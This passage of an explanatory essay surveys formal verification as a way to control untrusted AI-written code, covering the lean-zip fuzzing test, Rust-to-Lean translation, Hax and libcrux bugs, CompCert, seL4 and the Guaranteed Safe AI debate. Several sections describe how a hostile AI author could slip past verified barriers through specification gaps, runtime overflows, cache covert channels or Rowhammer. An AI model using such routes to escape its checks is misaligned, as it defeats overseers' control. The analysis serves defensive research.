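| Compiler, assembler and linker | Produce machine code that behaves like the source |
| Runtime library | Handle memory, arrays, files and arithmetic as the model assumes |
| Operating system | Carry out the program's requests correctly and keep other programs out of its memory |
| Hardware | Execute each instruction as its manual describes and keep stored data intact |

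Some of these layers have a formal model that people can compare with the real component. Others, often the linker and the operating system, have none, as *QED at Large* (2020) notes in a survey of verified software.

A hostile author can search for a program that meets the specification in the model and misbehaves only under a particular compiler or runtime.

### The lean-zip test

Lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found in a great many programs. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude write it with little human guidance, and de Moura described the result in February 2026. Claude wrote a readable implementation in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is:

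*For every sequence of fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level, compressing the data and decompressing the result gives back the original data.*

De Moura calls the size limit an artifact of the proof. Lean requires ordinary functions to terminate, and one way to ensure this is to give a function a fixed number of steps, known as *fuel*. Claude chose a limit for which it could complete the proof. By June, Lean's developers were presenting a version that replaces the fixed one-gigabyte limit with a maximum output size chosen by the caller, and the theorem holds for any data up to that size.

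In either version, the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker can send a malformed archive that the compressor would never produce, and this theorem doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with it.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The blog's author removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, so that the AI agent running the test, also Claude, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent had a fuzzer and several tools that detect memory errors. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, starting from 359 sample files, and wrote 48 more files modelled on known flaws in zlib. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it.

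None of the crashes came from a memory error in the verified code. They led to two faults elsewhere.

One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which could write more data into a block of memory than the block could hold. To allocate an array, the runtime added the size of a header to the requested size without checking that the sum fitted in 64 bits. For an enormous request, the sum wrapped around to a small number, and the runtime reserved far too little memory. When the post appeared, every version of Lean 4 had the bug, and a fix was awaiting approval.

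The other was a denial of service in the parser for ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this parser, which read the data size from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking it against the actual file size. A tiny file could therefore crash the program if its header listed more data than any computer can hold. The standard unzip program makes this check, and adding it to lean-zip would fix the bug.

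The two faults are connected, because the parser could pass a false size to the runtime and trigger the overflow. A parser proved never to request more than the file contains would have protected lean-zip from both, although other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime fault.

Some readers objected that the headline was misleading because the theorem is true, Lean's kernel had accepted nothing false, and both faults lay outside the proved code, as the post acknowledges. They are right about the theorem, but people run the whole program, and a crash in a part without a proof is just as harmful. The test showed that lean-zip as a whole was not free of bugs, though some readers could easily have concluded from the announcement that it was.

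The verified code's clean record is also limited evidence that the proofs prevented bugs, because Lean's language rules prevent most memory errors in ordinary Lean code, with or without proofs. In its own assessment, Claude attributed the record to Lean's type system. A Lean version of zlib without proofs might have done equally well.

Lean-zip had no hostile author, but someone who knew of the runtime's fault could write a program that meets its specification in the model and deliberately triggers the fault. The certificate would be valid, yet the running program could do something the theorem rules out. Flaws in the runtime can also undermine the checking itself, as happened when the reference counter overflowed.

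### Translating Rust into Lean

Most software is written in languages other than Lean, so someone has to translate it into Lean before proving anything about it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes doing this for cryptographic Rust code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two projects whose software produces short proofs that a computation ran correctly.

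1. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean. One route uses Charon, which turns Rust into a simpler intermediate language, and Aeneas, which turns that into Lean functions. The other uses Hax, which starts from an earlier stage of the Rust compiler's work. Either way, loops become recursive functions, and each arithmetic operation either returns a result or reports a failure such as an overflow.
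2. People write the specification, or take it from a library of cryptographic definitions.
3. People and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs.
4. Lean's kernel checks every proof.

The kernel checks only that the translated function is a well-formed definition. It has no access to the Rust code, so if a translator turned "less than" into "at most", the kernel would accept a valid proof about the wrong function. The translation tools Charon, Aeneas and Hax therefore remain in the trusted computing base. Klaus and colleagues write that AI output can't compromise soundness because the kernel checks every proof, which holds for the proofs but doesn't cover translation errors.

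Their most complete result concerns a function that combines two values of a polynomial in one step of a larger protocol. They proved that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows if the inputs are within stated limits, and that the result matches the protocol's mathematical definition. But Aeneas couldn't translate the function that Plonky3 uses, because that function works for many types of number, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote it for 64-bit integers and proved the theorem about the new version. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the kernel has checked no proof of that.

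A hostile author could exploit such a rewrite by putting harmful behaviour in the original and leaving it out of the version used for the proof. The receiver can prevent this by running the translated version. Extending the translator to handle the original is better still, and Klaus and colleagues also prefer to fix gaps in the tools where they can. Microsoft's engineers use Aeneas on the Rust version of SymCrypt without restricting programmers to a special subset of the language.

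Another function sets how far each round of the protocol may reduce the size of the problem. Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about it, and Aleph proved two in February 2026. The other four still contained `sorry` in place of a proof, although a summary in the paper lists all six as proved. One of the two theorems Aleph proved is described as limiting the function's result in every round, but the printed statement covers only rounds with no further input to come.

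Aleph did well on simple arithmetic and on following a program's branches, but people still had to find the loop invariants and choose the right algebra. The pipeline can't translate calls to outside libraries and doesn't cover *unsafe* Rust, where the programmer switches off some of the compiler's memory checks.

#### Gaps in Hax

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, examined how faithfully Hax translates Rust into F*, the other main language it supports. The translation has 35 stages, and nobody has proved that they preserve a program's meaning. Kobeissi wrote five small cryptographic examples that compiled, passed their tests and went through Hax without a warning, even though the proofs missed something important for security. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, lists the gaps and possible repairs:

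| Gap | Repair |
|---|---|
| If a `while` loop had no annotation for termination, Hax supplied a default under which F* could prove nothing about the loop's effect | Change the default, which takes one line |
| An addition that overflows stops the program in the model, but wraps around in the version that users run | Offer a model of the arithmetic in that version |
| Hax accepted any fact that the developer marked as assumed, even one that contradicted the code | Test each assumption for contradictions before using it |
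| Some operations, including rotating the bits of a number, had no definition, so F* couldn't tell a right rotation from a wrong one | Define them in terms of simpler operations |
| The translation drops Rust's references and the clean-up code that runs when a program discards a value | Translate from a later stage of the compiler, as Aeneas does |

F* fully accepted three of the five examples. The other two failed because of an unrelated limitation of F*, and projects often exempt such code from full checking. Kobeissi constructed the examples, so they show what checking could miss but not how often real code is affected. Symbolic Software found that Hax's verification works as claimed for simple calculations and loops with a fixed number of rounds. Klaus and colleagues knew of the analysis and kept to code of that kind.

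The repair for assumptions is partial because a false assumption may not contradict anything the solver is given. The receiver therefore still needs a list of permitted assumptions.

### Bugs in verified cryptographic libraries

HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, contains 245,000 lines of verified F* that a tool translates into C. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, recalls that in nine years the library's developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C code, such as the code that handles the order in which a processor stores bytes.

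Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also makes libcrux, a newer library that it verifies with Hax. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code without proofs, including another byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging system Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

On February 12, 2026, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) replied with three errors:

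- The specification for ML-KEM, the key-exchange method mentioned earlier, used the wrong constant for rounding.
- The same specification added two polynomials without first converting them to the same representation.
- A lemma claimed that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit.

The two specification errors didn't make the library compute wrong results, because the Rust code behind them was correct. They matter because a complete check of the proofs should have failed. The build accepted these modules without checking their proofs, although the project's documentation listed them as verified. Fixing this requires correcting the three statements and running the full check after every change. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have been misled, but a receiver who ran the kernel themselves and allowed no unproved assumptions would have caught the omission.

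### Compilers that come with a proof

The next step is to remove the compiler from the trusted computing base. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language. Its developers proved in Rocq that if it compiles a program that has no *undefined behaviour*, the assembly code behaves the same way as the source. Undefined behaviour means an operation for which the C standard prescribes no result, such as reading outside an array. The proof gives no guarantee for a program with undefined behaviour, so a hostile author could include some on purpose. The receiver therefore also needs a proof that the source has no undefined behaviour.

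In 2011, researchers tested eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and found bugs in all of them. In CompCert, they found six errors that silently produced wrong code, all in its *front end*, which reads the source and had no proof at the time. They also found that CompCert could generate an offset too large for the processor's instruction, which the assembler then rejected. They found no errors in CompCert's proved optimisations, but all the other compilers had errors in their optimisations. After about six processor-years of testing, they couldn't make the version of CompCert then in development produce wrong code. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to part of the front end, partly in response to their bug reports.

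The proof still ends before the machine code. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list what remains trusted, including the definition of C, Rocq's translation of CompCert into OCaml, the code that prints the assembly instructions, and the assembler and linker. Bugs have appeared in several of these places. CompCert printed the arguments of one rare instruction in the wrong order, and one variant of CompCert printed "and" instead of "not-and". On four types of processor, the code for copying a block of memory tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same, and so produced wrong machine code. The developers fixed all three bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé propose moving case distinctions like the register test into the proved part of the compiler.

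Even with these limits, CompCert is good enough for very demanding uses, such as the nuclear plant control system described in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). Its engineers avoid every CompCert extension that the proof doesn't cover, and Rocq rechecks the proof each time they build the compiler.

### Checking the compiled program

A receiver can also check the compiler's output for one particular program instead of proving the compiler correct. This method, *translation validation*, suits the hostile case because it covers exactly the program that the author chose.

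The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers proved it correct in Isabelle. They note that the original 2009 proof reached only the C code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now proves, for some types of processor, that the compiled code behaves the same as the C source, so nobody has to trust the compiler or the linker on those processors. The tool relies partly on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the developers say offer less assurance than a proof assistant, so some of the trust has moved from the compiler to the solvers.

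The developers publish the assumptions that remain:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the system are correct.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and the assembly code manages its caches and address tables properly.
- The conditions that the developers chose for the system's own use of memory are complete. They argue for this themselves, because Isabelle doesn't force them to include every condition.
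- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some disk and network controllers, don't overwrite the system.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers know that it doesn't, because it leaves out timing.

Verifying a program that runs on seL4 also requires a proof that seL4's formal specification matches the behavior its manual describes for programs. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has proved this. The difficult cases are requests that make a program wait until another program acts, since any number of unrelated events may happen in between. Sison reports that the proofs are nearly complete for a few such cases.

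#### Proofs about machine code

Proof-carrying code avoids the compiler, since its proofs are about machine code. In the 1996 version, the receiver still had to trust the rules that turned a program into a formula. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel proposed starting instead from the smallest possible set of axioms. A recent project described by zkSecurity has AI agents write assembly code for RISC-V processors and prove it correct in Lean. These proofs still depend on an accurate model of each instruction.

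Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, studied what a hostile author could hide in such code. A *weird machine* is unintended computation that an attacker causes by forcing a program into states its designers didn't foresee. The proof establishes that certain conditions hold at certain points in the program. Another program can do extra work between those points and still satisfy the same conditions, which Vanegue calls *proof aliasing*.

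This is partly the problem of a weak specification again and partly the result of an incomplete model of the machine. If the model omits part of the processor's state, a program can store information or compute there while every condition in the proof still holds. Vanegue considers Appel's approach more resistant because it also defines which parts of the machine each instruction leaves unchanged.

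The argument is theoretical, and Vanegue doesn't demonstrate an attack on a working system. Vanegue suggests using a logic that keeps count of how a program uses registers and memory, or combining proofs with digital signatures. Signatures would stop an outsider from altering the program but wouldn't help against an author who was hostile from the start.

### Timing, speculative execution and faulty hardware

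A functional specification leaves out response time, which can reveal a secret. De Moura gives the example of an AI-written library for secure connections that passes every test but branches on the bits of the secret key. The usual remedy is *constant-time* code, in which neither the branches nor the memory addresses depend on a secret.

A proof of this property has to cover the machine code, because a compiler may introduce a branch that the programmer avoided in the source code. Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux has no proof that the compiled program resists such attacks.

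Even then, the processor can leak information. It keeps recently used data in fast memory called a *cache*. It also predicts which way a branch will go and starts executing that path early (*speculative execution*). If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but changes to the cache remain. In a Spectre attack, a program detects those changes by timing its own memory accesses and uses them to recover secrets.

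A hostile author could use the same effect to send information deliberately. Sison describes a Trojan program that holds a secret and a Spy program with no permission to receive it. The Trojan changes what is in the cache by choosing which of its own data to read, and the Spy detects that some of its own reads have slowed. The Trojan could have a valid certificate, since its ordinary outputs may be exactly what the specification requires.

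The operating system can prevent this by giving each program a separate part of the cache. Where that is impossible, it can clear the shared state before switching programs and then wait until a fixed time, so that the time taken to clear it reveals nothing. Researchers who tried this on Intel-compatible (x86) and Arm processors found that the processors lacked some of the necessary instructions. An experimental RISC-V processor now has them, and Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 uses them correctly.

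*Granite* (2026) extends proof to the processor's design. It defines a contract of about 700 lines for part of the RISC-V instruction set, covering both what each instruction does and what it may leak. It then proves that a processor design, including its branch prediction, satisfies the contract. The receiver must still trust the contract, the models of memory and the outside world, Rocq's kernel, and the program that prints the design in the format that chip designers use. The manufactured chip must also match the design.

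Physical faults can still occur. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and seL4's developers state that their proof doesn't apply when that happens. Such random faults are rare, but a hostile program may be able to cause some faults deliberately. On certain memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called *Rowhammer*, and a program can do this while returning only correct results. Error-correcting memory makes these faults less likely to do harm, as does running an untrusted program on a separate machine that holds nothing worth attacking.

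## Does the guarantee hold against an AI of any ability?

No AI model, however good at mathematics, can write a certificate that makes a sound kernel accept a false statement. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a plan for controlling highly capable AI on this fact. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible, so people can check a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it shares their aims. They also argue that proof is the only method that can guarantee control.

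### From checked proofs to controlled machines

Their plan starts from proof-carrying code and extends it in steps.

1. People write the specifications, with help from AI. AI models find the algorithms, write the code and prove that it meets the specifications. A person has to understand only the specification and the checker, and one checker for the proof language Metamath is just 300 lines of Python.
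2. Computers refuse to run anything else. A graphics processor would check a program's proof before running the program, and a global standard would require all powerful processors to work this way.
3. The same kind of hardware controls other devices. A DNA synthesiser or a drone would act only after checking a proof that the action obeys a formal rule, called a *provable contract*.
4. Further rules determine who may change the contracts, for example by a vote. Networks of contracts would also make people and companies bear the costs that they impose on others.

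The theorem about sound kernels holds at every step, but the statements that need proof differ greatly. At the first step they describe a program. Later they describe a physical chip, then what a molecule or an aircraft does in the world, and finally how people respond to incentives. People understand programs far better than bodies or societies, so the later proofs rest on much weaker models.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon prove programs correct quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 has since proved 1,325 VeriContest theorems in about 35 hours, which suggests that they were right about that part. The main doubts now concern the specifications and the models.

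### What greater ability changes

A more able prover is no better at getting a sound kernel to accept a proof of a false statement, but it is more likely to find any point where a real system doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

People working with AI models found several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, and stronger models may find subtler ones. Defenders can still hope to fix them all, because a kernel is a fairly short program with a finite number of bugs. Once a bug is fixed, no AI can exploit it unless a later change brings it back.

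Specifications are a more persistent problem, because each new task needs its own. The worst program a specification allows is the same whoever writes the code, but a more able author will come closer to it than a weak one, who may never find it. If weaker models have submitted only harmless programs under a specification, that is poor evidence about what a stronger model will submit under it.

An able AI may also know of hardware effects that the people who modelled the hardware do not. The modellers can add each effect once they learn of it, but new hardware may bring others.

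| Weakness | What an adversary gains from more ability | How long a repair lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the kernel | It finds rarer bugs | As long as the repaired code stays in place |
| A gap in the specification | It comes closer to the worst program allowed | As long as people use that specification; a new task needs a new one |
| An effect that the model omits | It may notice effects that the modellers missed | Until new hardware or a new setting adds an effect |

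### A later proposal with an upper limit

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote a broader proposal with 15 others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. A *world model* predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks the AI or its outputs against both. The result may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or only an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Either result holds relative to the world model.

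Nora Ammann, another co-author and a leading defender of the approach, doesn't claim that it works against an AI of any ability. Her later *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) explicitly limits the approach to AI systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

Even below that ceiling, a proof's guarantee can fail because its model omits an effect. Rowhammer, for example, relies on ordinary electrical interference rather than new physics, but the usual logical model of memory leaves that interference out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physics of the hardware. They propose extending the proofs down to sensors, memory and processors, and including a protocol that reveals tampering. This would help against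 the effects that the extended proofs model.

### Does a missing proof mean that a system is unsafe?

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's *completeness* theorem (not his incompleteness theorems) to show that only proof is enough. In ordinary first-order logic, if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. They add that a computer has only finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

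If a finite machine with a complete description is safe, a proof of its safety exists in principle, because a list of every state it can reach would be one. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion possible states, so the proof may be too long for anyone to find or write down. A failed search for a proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

An incomplete description can also make it impossible to prove that a safe machine is safe. Suppose the axioms describe a motor and its controller but omit the fact that the motor is unplugged. The real motor is safe, but nobody can prove from these axioms that it will never start, because they also fit a motor that is plugged in. If the description is wrong, an unsafe machine can have a proof of safety.

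The argument does support the weaker conclusion that without a proof, people can't be certain a system will withstand a very able adversary. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every system without one will fail.

### Specifying harm

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to make and spread a virus. To prevent this, they propose that the AI that designs molecules, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones should each operate only if given a proof of safety.

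Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that nobody can write the theorem for the synthesiser. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the virus and a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and estimates that microbiology would need about a thousand more years of progress.

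Ammann answers that a proof doesn't need an exact prediction. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it can't infect people. That means modelling each viral protein together with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable if the aim is caution. Ammann concedes that even this is beyond current capabilities. The proposal also treats "harmless" as "unable to enter a human cell", so a DNA sequence that does harm in some other way could pass.

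One reader objected that Dickson's essay attacks a broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make, since they mention synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. The objection is fair for that example, because people can list known pathogens. It doesn't apply to Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, which requires a proof that a new design is safe for humans.

Software has a similar problem. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a commenter says that proving a program keeps behaving correctly under attack is difficult but possible, because the theorem concerns only that program. The commenter considers it far harder to prove that a program will never harm any other system. For instance, the program might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, so the proof would have to cover every such server.

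Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many useful specifications are easy to write, such as one requiring that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Even this specification takes care to write, as the login program discussed earlier shows, but people can do it, whereas nobody knows how to write a complete definition of harm.

### Uncertain models of the world

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. Dickson points out that this proof didn't guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

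Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a proof covers n steps. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, the guarantee is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The AI's own choices also affect which situations arise, so ε must cover the worst situation the AI could bring about. An error rate measured in typical situations may be much too low.

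A model can also avoid exact predictions. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This limit can hold even if the model can't predict the exact temperature, and a proof that relies only on the limit is then safe to use. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, which means it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more.

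Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. In one design, a capable AI controls the machine, with a simpler, more cautious controller as a backup. The proof only has to show that the cautious controller could still bring the machine back to safety a few steps ahead, not that the AI's whole plan is safe. If the AI's next steps would take the machine beyond where the cautious controller could recover it, that controller takes over.

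The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can detect some cases where it isn't. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* disagrees, praising the monitoring but calling it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The commenter also doubts that anyone can build a sound model that is precise enough to be useful, which is a more serious objection. A model that permits every outcome is sound, but it can't be used to prove that a system is safe.

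People are especially hard to model. In another comment on the post, a reader asks how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. Ammann had already excluded chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The approach suits fields with well-established science, such as the control of electrical grids and supply chains.

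Omohundro is more optimistic and argued in reply to Dickson that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena. Another commenter countered that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws. They usually choose a separate approximation for each problem, fit it to measurements and add a margin for what it leaves out. Knowing the laws doesn't give engineers those approximations or prove that they are accurate enough. Omohundro's other reply, that people should design systems to be verifiable from the start, is more practical.

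### Large neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can prove much about a large AI model by analysing its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Even a small language model is far too big for existing verification tools. Treating its rounded numbers as exact would simplify the mathematics, but the proof would then describe a different system.

Tegmark and Omohundro mostly agree, and expect that the programs people end up running won't be neural networks. They think networks learn better than other software, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can carry it out equally well. An AI could write down its own knowledge as code, or another AI could extract it by studying the network. They concede that the first method may require AI at about human level, which some researchers think would come too late. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that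 ordinary code will match neural networks at what they do best, and nobody has yet extracted all the abilities of a leading language model as readable code.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simpler reply, that the verifier can check each output before anyone uses it, without explaining the network, just as a receiver checks a program and its certificate without studying the AI that wrote them. This works when the output is a program or a plan with a clear specification. Ammann suggests that the receiver could also demand a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information.

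The objection is also weaker for small networks that control machines. A prover can look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls at every step until the machine settles into a stable state, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. Such a function may be hard to find but is much easier to check. The proof still depends on an accurate model of the machine.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

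A synthesiser could come with a valid proof that its design can't make certain sequences. Dickson asks how the buyer can know that the actual machine matches that design, with no faulty part or secret addition. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can inspect even less.

Ammann proposes using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to show which system a proof belongs to. This helps if the buyer can trust the hardware, a condition Ammann accepts. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan of a British government research programme, still lists matching proofs to systems as a problem that needs further work.

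### Proofs for particular programs and interfaces

The history of that programme shows how ambitions have changed. The original plan of early 2024 aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, timely international agreement seemed less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It had also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for verification. In late 2025, a newsletter called *Progress in GSAI*, after the initials of Guaranteed Safe AI, had already changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*

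Some people who work on formal methods for AI security now defend a much more modest view. They want proofs for particular programs that many others depend on, such as the software for SSH, the remote-login protocol, but they don't try to specify human values or prove that an AI model is safe. They also want verified interfaces for untrusted AI. In one design, an AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a human-written specification.

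This works best for code that only computes a result from an input, because a specification can cover everything such code returns. Code that acts on networks or physical machines is much harder to specify. Defenders of the modest view also concede that most proofs don't cover *side channels*, such as response time and power use. A sufficiently capable AI might therefore defeat a verified barrier, so they treat proof as one layer of protection among several.

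They are betting that AI will become good enough to verify important software before it can defeat the other layers. Progress in 2026 suggests that AI will become good enough at verification, but nobody knows how much time remains before it can defeat those layers.

Several participants in the older dispute accept much of this view. Omohundro told Dickson's readers that the aim was to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, and one reader called this a useful supplement but only a partial solution. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that verified security software and sensors may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not.

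Safety planning is also starting to include formal methods. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) set out to explore them as boundaries on AI in critical infrastructure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence among others, such as expert judgement. The value of that evidence depends on sound proofs, clearly stated assumptions and a close match between the verified model and the deployed system.
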